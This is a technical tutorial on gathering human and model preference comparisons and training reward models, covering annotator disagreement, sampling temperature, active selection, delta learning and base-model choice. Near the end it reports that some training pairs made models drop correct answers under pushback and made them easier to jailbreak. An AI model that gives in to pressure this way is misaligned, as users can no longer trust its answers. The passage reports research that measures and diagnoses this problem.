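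*Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. The two screened experts who labelled each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even so, the experts' labels and crowdworkers' labels put the six models in the same order. This suggests that averages over thousands of labels can be reliable even when many individual labels are doubtful.

Filtering can produce much higher agreement figures. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked individual labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset against the other labels on the same pair. The individual labels matched the others 96% of the time when the other annotators had a weak preference and 100% when that preference was stronger. But the check included only pairs on which the other annotators were unanimous. Wang, Zeng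 and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had also removed outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements when they built the dataset.

### Answers that are too good or too alike

Annotators can disagree about a strong model's answers just as they do about a weak one's. As Meta's model improved from week to week, annotators rated many more pairs as negligibly different and fewer as significantly different. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect in long answers from research systems. People agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when they compared only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

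The answers may also be alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that language models give very similar answers even to open-ended questions. Replacing the annotators with an automatic judge does not solve this, because both reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers similar in quality.

If both answers are good, the obvious remedy is to use harder prompts. Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move to more complex ones. Annotators with more expertise may also notice differences that others miss. HelpSteer3 required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. If qualified annotators still can't choose between two good answers, more labels on those prompts are probably not worth buying.

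Hedged ratings can also reflect how a vendor trains its annotators. In HelpSteer3, most preferences on general, science and code prompts were fairly strong, while those on multilingual prompts clustered around "equal". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest this may be because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators or because the multilingual prompts were easier.

### Finding the problem with a pilot

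A pilot of about 200 prompts, with two answers to each and three annotators per pair, is enough to find most of these problems. The collector should ask for a one-sentence reason with every choice, as in HelpSteer3, and add about 20 control pairs with an obvious winner. If annotators agree on the control pairs but not on the model's answers, the problem is probably the answers. Reading behaviour is another clue, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often.

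| What the pilot shows | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagree, and most answers are poor | Add a "both bad" label, and return to SFT if they use it often |
| Annotators disagree, and most answers are good | Use harder prompts or more expert annotators |
| Clear and doubtful choices look the same in the data | Record the strength of each preference |
| Win rates rise from round to round, but answers still look poor | Rate a sample of answers on a fixed scale |
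| Nearly all answers share a fault | Have annotators edit the better answer |
| The two answers are almost the same | Sample more varied answers |
| There are many varied pairs but money for few labels | Select pairs actively |
| Most choices turn on basic faults | Collect a small batch, train, and sample again |

### Labels for bad answers and weak preferences

HelpSteer3 lets annotators indicate that neither answer in a pair is valid, and it drops the pair if even one of its three to five annotators does so. This rule can discard many pairs when the model is weak. If each annotator independently used the label on 10% of pairs, the rule would remove 27% of pairs with three annotators and 41% with five. At 30%, it would remove 66% and 83%.

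The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses one label for ties between equally good answers and another for pairs where both answers are bad or the comparison is impossible to judge. Separating good ties from bad ones is sensible because they call for opposite changes. Splitting "both bad" from "cannot judge" would be better still, because a pair can be impossible to judge when the problem is an unclear prompt rather than the model's answers.

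Annotators can overuse ties. In a study of expert aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26% across annotators, and those who used more ties agreed less with the group. An even-numbered scale forces a choice, but annotators then have to guess when the answers are equal.

Discarding every pair of bad answers wastes some useful comparisons, since Lambert points out that a model can learn from well-labelled comparisons even when all the answers are wrong. A reasonable compromise is to ask which answer is better and whether that answer is acceptable. The collector can then keep the clear preferences, send prompts with no acceptable answer to people who write demonstrations, and track the share of acceptable answers over time.

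Recording the strength of a preference adds little work. Meta used it to set a margin m in the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

The larger of the two versions tested set m to 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "unsure". If the two scores are equal, the loss is 3.05 for a significant preference and 0.69 for an unsure one, so training pushes the scores of clear pairs further apart. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on significant preferences and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall.

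Khorasani and colleagues report larger gains from using preference strength in DPO. Their best version beat ordinary DPO in 65% to 68% of comparisons on HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as the judge. That version also adjusted for answer length and for differences between prompts, so preference strength accounts for only part of the improvement.

Researchers can also use the strength of a preference to filter comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" preferences because participants repeated the weaker ones inconsistently. This filter needs care when the starting model is weak, because the strongest preferences may mostly concern answers that ignore the question, while the weaker ones contain the finer distinctions that the model will need later.

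### Absolute ratings and edits

Ratings on a fixed scale can show whether the winning answers are good, but they are a poor replacement for comparisons. The annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* agreed more when they compared two items than when they rated them one at a time. They also used the scale differently, so the same rating may mean different things from different people. Individual annotators' averages ranged from 2.3 to 3.7 out of 5, and the share of their ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

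Clear descriptions of each level should reduce this problem. *AIR* (2025) includes a prompt that shows an AI judge both answers and asks for a score from 0 to 9, where 4 or 5 means an adequate answer with notable gaps. Human annotators could use the same kind of scale on perhaps a tenth of the pairs. In a similar check, Meta had three people rate each answer in a test set on a seven-point scale and found that its reward models' scores broadly followed the ratings.

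When nearly all the model's answers share a fault, an annotator can correct the better one. In the jumper example, replacing "boiling water" with "cool water" creates a comparison that isolates the mistake. The edited answer can also be used as a demonstration for SFT. Editing takes longer than choosing, so it makes sense to reserve it for faults that more sampling doesn't fix.

Edited answers may not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry can represent preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate distributions. An edited answer breaks this condition because it depends heavily on the original. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so edits may still work.

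To measure the effect of a poor fit, they simulated preferences that the Bradley–Terry model could not represent. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the model fitted. They did not simulate edits, so a poor fit could add more or less error for edited answers. As a precaution, people collecting comparisons can mix edited pairs with ordinary ones and test the reward model separately on each.

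### Sampling more varied answers

If the two answers are nearly identical, the simplest change is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities for the next token. In the earlier example, a model picks one of two openings 95% of the time at a temperature of 1, so only 9.5% of pairs contain both. At 1.5, the more common opening falls to 88%, and about 22% of pairs contain both.

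Higher temperatures also make bad tokens more likely. For example, if one sensible token has a probability of 98% and the other 2% is spread evenly over 1,000 nonsensical tokens, the chance of choosing a nonsensical token rises to 11% at a temperature of 1.2 and 43% at 1.5. A weak model may then produce pairs in which one answer is clearly better only because the other is incoherent.

The best sampling temperature changes as the model changes. After RLHF, Meta got the highest-scoring answers at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 when it sampled between 10 and 100 answers to a prompt. It recommends readjusting the temperature during training. To get more varied comparisons, Meta also took the two answers in each comparison from different variants of its model.

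Another option is to ask the model for different answers. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent sampling with two alternatives, asking for several answers at once and asking for them one at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. Both alternatives gave more varied answers of comparable quality. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) proposes a related method, negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer depends on the others so that they are less alike.

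These methods need a model that can follow the request, so they may not work with a base model. They also change the prompt, so the model might rarely write the same answers when users ask the question normally. Developers can also use answers from other models, but those differ even more from what the model being trained would write.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection starts with more pairs than the labeling budget allows and labels only the most useful ones. Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with answers from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with 10 answers each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. They then used one of the rules to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random subset of 20,000, and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

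Their preferred rule, D-optimal selection, uses the features from the reward model's last hidden layer. It adds up the Fisher information of the comparisons in a batch and looks for the batch whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is large only if the comparisons are informative about many different combinations of features, so a hundred copies of one informative pair would score badly. D-optimal selection and a version that also counted earlier labels gave the best and most stable results. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped.

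Comparing answers to different prompts brought further gains, perhaps because such answers differ more than two answers to the same prompt. However, an existing reward model supplied all the labels in these experiments, and people may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law.

A simpler rule is to choose the pairs whose result is most uncertain under the reward model. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, found that this worked best for ranking simulated essays when the noise was low or moderate. Their model gives every essay its own quality score, so it treats any two essays as different, and comparing two evenly matched essays is always informative. A reward model for language-model answers scores them using shared features, so the same rule can waste labels on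 pairs of paraphrases.

At the highest noise levels, a different rule, which selects the comparisons that best separate the essays' scores, produced better rankings. Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced 30% of the results with random choices and found little effect on the final ranking at moderate noise. Such errors have a larger effect on a single pair. With a reward gap of 1, they would raise the number of labels needed for a reliable majority from about 10 to about 23. The full ranking is less affected because each essay appears in many comparisons.

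Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for selecting close pairs from existing datasets. They used a trained DPO model to find the 10% of comparisons with the smallest difference in implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference. Training on this 10% gave better results than training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of their tests.

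They argue that close pairs produce larger updates in DPO. But the size of an update also depends on how differently a weight change affects the two answers, and for near-duplicates that difference is small. Their method ranks pairs only after someone has labelled them, so it saves training time but not annotation. The pairs it ranks highest include those where the trained model disagrees with the label, and some of those labels may be wrong.

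A collector can also mix two kinds of comparison. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, pair the answer that currently looks best with either another strong answer or one whose chance of winning is very uncertain. Weighting the two kinds equally worked best in their test, which used a two-variable optimisation problem rather than text.

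Active selection is probably least useful in the first round. Shen and colleagues note that active selection needs features that already capture meaningful differences, and a reward model trained on few labels may not have them. Random pairs are a sensible choice for the first few hundred labels.

### Collecting in rounds

Comparisons about basic faults quickly become outdated. Once the model has learned to answer the question and finish its sentences, more labels on those faults add almost nothing, so the developer needs comparisons between its new answers. These also help keep the reward model accurate on the new answers.

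Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using its latest models at the time to write the answers. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, partly because there were more annotators and they had more experience. As a result, less than half a percent of the comparisons were between answers from the earliest models.

A developer with a budget of 10,000 comparisons could follow the same pattern with batches of 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000. After training on each batch, the developer should repeat the pilot on the new model. If most choices still depend on the same basic fault, a few hundred demonstrations or edits may fix it more cheaply than the next batch of comparisons. If annotators can now barely tell the answers apart, the next batch needs harder prompts or more varied answers.

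Contracts can make this difficult. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with teams hoping to see clear improvements by the fourth or fifth week. Teams often discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. A team whose training pipeline isn't ready may have to keep paying for comparisons between answers from a model it doesn't trust. Postponing the work isn't always possible, since vendors may have booked their annotators weeks ahead. Running the pilot and at least one small training round before signing is much cheaper.

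## Using other models' answers in the comparisons

If every answer a model writes about the wine-stained jumper recommends boiling water, comparing those answers will never teach it to recommend cool water. Another model can supply an answer that does. Many open training recipes take both answers in a pair from other models.

### Many models and one judge

The best-known method comes from UltraFeedback, the public dataset that supplied Zephyr's comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes its pairing rule. For each prompt, four models from a larger pool each write an answer, and a strong model scores all four. The top-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one.

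Tülu 3 used a similar rule on about 271,000 prompts. Its answers came from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and GPT-4o scored them for roughly $10,000. The recipe assumes that an 8-billion-parameter model needs to be trained on answers better than its own.

### Pairs of weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption by proposing that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected answer in some useful respect. They call this difference in quality the delta.

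The simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headings in the training answers | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings than before. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two made it turn nearly every word into a heading. With DPO, the model learned the direction of the difference between the two answers and went far beyond either example. This is useful when the preferred answer is more accurate, but a nuisance when it just has more headings.

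An earlier pilot, which helped to suggest the idea, used ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better, and trained two Llama models on what was left. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Model and comparisons | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
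|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO produced small gains, but SFT on the same chosen answers clearly made the model worse. Reversing the labels in the last test lowered the score to 63.2, so DPO training alone does not explain the gain.

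The largest experiment started from the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint that had been through SFT only. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but dropped the judge and the large models. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. These scores cover 11 benchmarks:

| Comparisons | Score of the model writing the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
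|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | – | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the original recipe while using about 6% as much computation to generate answers. Labeling the larger model's answer as the better one was a decent substitute for using a judge. GPT-4o's labels agreed with this rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave a score of 62.9. The small-model recipe also matched the original comparisons for another model, OLMo 2 7B.

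### Why a difference can be enough

When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, each label records only which model wrote which answer. Let p_C and p_R be the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. By Bayes' rule, if the two answers are y₁ and y₂, the chance that y₁ is the chosen one is

σ( log( p_C(y₁|x) / p_R(y₁|x) ) − log( p_C(y₂|x) / p_R(y₂|x) ) )

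This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log( p_C / p_R ) as the reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, identify this log-ratio as the reward that best explains such labels. Putting it into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x) )^(1/β)

Anything the two models do equally often cancels out, including mistakes they share. Whatever they do differently gets exaggerated, because 1/β is usually well above 1. Suppose the only difference is that the chosen model shows its working 60% of the time and the rejected model 50%. A policy that starts at 50% would reach 98% at the optimum with β = 0.1. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, and training for too long can make results worse.

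Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. In one of their examples, a student that is right 80% of the time learns to prefer the labels of a 70% accurate teacher to those of a 60% accurate one. With more than 2,000 input features, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. This is because the stronger teacher's weights are closer to the correct direction, and the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's.

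The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement. In the same setup, if the two teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, the student can reach at most about 80.2%. If their errors lie in the same direction and so mostly cancel, it can reach about 87%. This is a reason to take both answers from one model family, though a language model is far more complicated than this classifier.

### How good the answers need to be

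Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu checkpoint on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

The quality of the chosen answers still mattered when it was low. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model helped less than their gap would predict, probably because that model scored 11 points below the one being trained. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones added little. SFT results kept improving as the answers got better, but even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. SFT may have had less to add because the checkpoint had already been trained on strong demonstrations.

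Two pairings made the model worse, those in which the 72B model's answer was chosen over the 32B or the 14B model's. During training, the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, since training then suppresses good behaviour. If they are right, a pair of excellent answers is poor training data for a weak model, even if a judge can reliably rank them.

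### What the result refutes

These experiments show that chosen answers need not be better than the model's own. They also come close to a fair test of low-scoring pairs, which the earlier work lacked, because the weak answers here did differ in quality.

We can learn much less from these results about weak starting models, because only the data were weak. Every model that Geng and colleagues trained had already been through SFT, and the Llama Instruct models had been through preference training too. The results give no evidence that weak pairs would be enough for a base model that cannot yet follow a format, and the DPO runs that Raghavendra and colleagues did without SFT suggest they would not be.

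"Weak" also describes a model's average score, and a weak model can still outperform Tülu on a particular benchmark. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on the MATH benchmark, while the Tülu checkpoint scored 31.2% before training and 42.6% after, so the chosen answers for mathematics came from a much stronger model. The IFEval results are clearer evidence that a weaker model's answers can help. Qwen scored 64.0%, below Tülu's 71.3%, and training still raised Tülu to 78.6%. Similarly, Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than Tülu at GSM8K, but its answers helped raise Tülu's score from 76.0% to 81.5%.

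The result doesn't mean that every pair of bad answers is worth labelling. The Qwen pairs had a dependable average difference in quality across nearly 265,000 prompts. Two bad answers sampled from the same weak model may have no such difference, and an annotator's choice between them doesn't create one.

### Later use in open models

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on later open models from the institute behind Tülu 3, describes two uses of delta learning. In one, for the reasoning model, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. A development model had an average score of 70.3 before training on these answers. Continuing SFT on the chosen answers lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also worked better after DPO, reaching 74.1, compared with 71.9 directly after SFT.

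Olmo 3's developers adopted the pairing rule but left out the more surprising half of the hypothesis, which concerns training on weak chosen answers. Their chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which itself scored 83.2. They suspect that SFT made the model worse because it had already trained on better demonstrations.

For the non-reasoning model, they first updated the older recipe with a better judge and newer models. This brought no improvement over the previous dataset, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. The recipe began to work when they had weak models answer every prompt and chose the worst answer as the rejected one. Mixing these judged pairs with Qwen3 pairs worked better than using either alone. Melikidze and colleagues list SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, as another release that used delta learning.

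Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that the idea also held up for reasoning. Their 8-billion-parameter model gained about as much from learning to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's as from learning to prefer DeepSeek-R1 solutions with correct final answers to those with incorrect ones. Using a stronger model for the chosen solutions hardly changed the mathematics results but steadily improved science and coding.

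A second experiment makes the explanation less clear. Lee and colleagues paired one model's solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong. Training on pairs in which a right solution was preferred to a wrong one raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but even training with the wrong solution preferred gave some improvement. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Because the gains are small, some of the improvement may also have little to do with which solution was better.

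### Unwanted differences

A fixed pair of models also differs in ways the developer never meant to teach. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that someone who saw only the bullet points could then identify the chosen answer with accuracy

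½ + ½ · |0.8 − 0.3| = 75%

Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because each of the two models writes in the same style across prompts. When the answers come from a varied pool of models and a judge chooses between them, the model that often uses bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points predict the label less well.

Curci and colleagues took a judged dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and regenerated its answers with fixed pairs of models, without a judge. The original comparisons raised that model's average score by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Fixed pairs also did worse for the other models the team trained, which had up to 8 billion parameters. For one pair, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate chosen from rejected mathematics answers perfectly. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge,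 helped three of the four models tested, but the results remained well below those with judged data.

This conflicts with the Tülu result, and nobody has fully explained why. Answer length may be part of the reason. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, whereas the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. But Curci and colleagues also tried OLMo 2 pairs with almost no difference in length, and those gave poor results too.

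Some differences between models are not visible in the comparison data. Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions, objected to their correct answers, and counted how often they switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on only the Qwen3 pairs gave 35%, and reversing the labels gave 0.6%. Training on the judged half of the data raised the rate much less. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, yet the comparisons contained no examples of a model giving in, and removing as many as 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect.

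Safety can get worse for the same reason. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, and after training on answers from that pair, Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The original Tülu 3 comparisons also lowered it, to 79.1%.

### Own answers or borrowed ones

Comparisons between on-policy answers, meaning answers written by the model being trained, have a theoretical advantage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO on a fixed dataset is only guaranteed to approach the optimum if the data cover every answer the policy might move towards. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of answers near the reference model, because it measures the KL penalty on fresh samples, and that penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. DPO doesn't measure the penalty on fresh samples, which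 is how the policy in the earlier three-answer example could put 90% of its probability on an answer outside the data.

Song and colleagues address this problem by adding a KL penalty to DPO, measured on new samples from the policy. These samples need no labels, so the method can suit a developer who has comparisons of other models' answers and some spare computing power.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems and language models. On-policy sampling helped most when the best answers were far from what the reference model usually writes. Methods that lower the probability of bad answers also beat those that only imitate good ones, which fits the contrast between DPO and SFT in the delta learning experiments.

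The first finding poses a problem for weak models. They have the most to gain from on-policy training because their best answers are far from what they usually produce, but their early samples contain few good answers to reward. Several rounds of collection can solve this if each round produces somewhat better answers. Otherwise, the good answers have to come from another source, such as other models.

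Later results have been more favorable to off-policy answers, which come from a source other than the model being trained. Geng and colleagues' Qwen pairs contained nothing written by the Tülu checkpoint, yet training on them worked as well as training on a dataset that included on-policy answers. Sharma and colleagues had also found that swapping Llama's and Mistral's comparisons made little difference. These experiments show that off-policy answers can work well, but neither compared them with repeated rounds of fresh on-policy comparisons, so whether they work equally well remains untested here.

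With public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues take the precaution of fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO. Answers borrowed from other models complicate this precaution. If the pairs are deliberately weak, that step would probably do harm, since SFT on weak chosen answers lowered scores in every test.

### Choosing pairs from a large pool

Melikidze and colleagues built a system that chooses one pair of answers to label for each prompt. All 30 models in the pool answer the prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs. A group of small reward models estimates each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then selects two answers, a language-model judge compares them, and the reward models train on the result before the next batch.

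Two proposed selection rules look for pairs of answers with a wide gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every answer from the uncertain estimates and picks the answer with the highest score, then picks the one with the lowest in the same way. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other most decisively, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Both rules still explore, because an answer with an uncertain score can look very good or very bad.

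The table shows gains in percentage points over the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, on four benchmarks after DPO and on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
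| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Trying to pick the two best answers did worse than picking at random, because the answers in each pair were similarly good. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons gained only 1.6 points after DPO, although uncertainty matters more when the aim is to maximise Fisher information for a reward model. DPO worked better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs.

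The fixed Qwen3 pair did best with DPO and needed no labels, but much of its lead came from AlpacaEval. The pair was by far the worst source for a reward model, and it did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. A developer who plans to train a reward model should therefore not rely on a single pair of models.

The method saves labels, but the system still generates 30 answers to every prompt. That makes sense when experts judge the answers, but may not when a cheap model does. A smaller pool of models would reduce the cost, provided it included some that were clearly weaker.

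### A rule for choosing the source

The developer can use the coverage test to start deciding when to use other models' answers. If the best of several samples is acceptable and annotators can see real differences between samples, most of the comparisons should use the model's own answers. These show the mistakes it actually makes, and the developer can refresh them after each round. For prompts on which every sample fails, the developer can add an outside answer.

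If even the starting model's best samples are poor and a stronger model is available, it is worth training on the stronger model's answers as demonstrations first, then repeating the coverage test. If comparisons are still needed, the answers should come from a pool that includes strong models, weak models and the model being trained. A judge should pick a good answer and a clearly worse one for each pair, because pairing two excellent answers is risky when the model being trained can't write either.

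Preference pairs made from deliberately weak answers suit a model that has already been through SFT when there is no stronger model to learn from or no money for a judge. The chosen answers should be roughly as good as the model's own on the skills that matter, and at least half a point better than the rejected answers on a five-point scale. Using several pairs of models from different families to write the answers is safer than using one pair.

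Whenever a developer borrows answers from other models, it should first compare those models on length, formatting, resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to stand by a correct answer. If the preferred model is worse on any of these, the trained model may become worse on it too. Before generating the rest of the data, the developer can train once on 5,000 borrowed pairs and once on 5,000 judged comparisons from a mixed pool. Comparing the results would show whether the cheaper borrowed pairs are good enough.

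## Building the reward model

Developers who use PPO or another policy-gradient method next need a reward model, which they don't have to build from the weak model they are trying to improve. A reward model built from a stronger model may score responses more accurately, but one built from a different model than the policy sometimes works badly in training.

### From language model to judge

A language model turns the text it has read so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers, and the last layer uses them to score each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a single row of 4,096 weights, w, which gives one score for the whole answer:

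r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the answer. Developers then use the Bradley–Terry loss to train the new weights, and usually the rest of the network, on comparisons between answers.

Only the new row of weights, w, starts untrained. If the network has almost the same hidden state for an answer that recommends cool water for a wool jumper and one that recommends boiling water, no choice of w can give them very different scores. Training also changes the hidden states, but if no comparison involves wool, the reward model depends on what the language model had already learned about wool.

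Model quality therefore enters twice, through the network that judges and through the answers it learned to judge. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, varied both. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and for most of them the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good answer out of four. They trained 120 reward models on two sets of comparisons: about 270,000 from Tülu 3, and about 80,000 that a company called Skywork selected from public datasets. These are the best scores for three of the networks:

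| Network | Tülu comparisons | Skywork comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Changing the network mattered about as much as changing the data, and in mathematics it mattered more. The Qwen reward model scored 71.6% in mathematics, higher than a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama.

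Most developers train a reward model for a single pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. A single pass through 82,000 comparisons also worked best in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA report on reasoning models. But eight of Malik and colleagues' 18 best reward models were trained for two passes, so both are worth trying.

### Which network to start from

In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, were built on a Llama 3 model. RewardBench consists of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, so guessing scores 50%. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested whether Llama's popularity was justified. They trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same small set of human preference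 data, searching for the best learning rate for each.

Replacing the Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. These are relative gains, so 14% on a score of 70 would be about 10 points. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently did better than Llama. The models that did best are now old, but the comparison shows how much using a default model can lower the score when the data stay the same.

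The experiments took about 4,500 GPU hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a starting model with less computation. Scores on several ordinary benchmarks correlated with reward-model scores at 0.8 or higher. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, but no single benchmark reliably identified the very best models. A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, IFEval and the number of parameters did better. Its picks overlapped 18% more, on average, with the true top five to ten. They fitted the final formula to the same 40 models, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Developers can use benchmarks to make a shortlist, but they still have to train reward models from the candidates.

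Larger reward models usually judge answers more accurately. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 95.2 with a 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller reward models also gave more weight to an answer's style than to its overall quality. This matters when the policy is weak, because copying the style of a good answer may be easier for it than copying the content.

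A newer model is not always a better judge. Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, scored 46.4 in its thinking mode, which is worse than guessing. With thinking turned off, it scored 91.7, still below the older Qwen2.5 14B's 93.2. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that their comparisons did not suit the thinking mode, and that Qwen3's training focused on reasoning rather than general preferences.

### Which training stage to start from

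The developers of Tülu 3 released a checkpoint from each stage of its training, so both research teams could build reward models from all of them. The two columns come from different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Network | Ahrabian and colleagues, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
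| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
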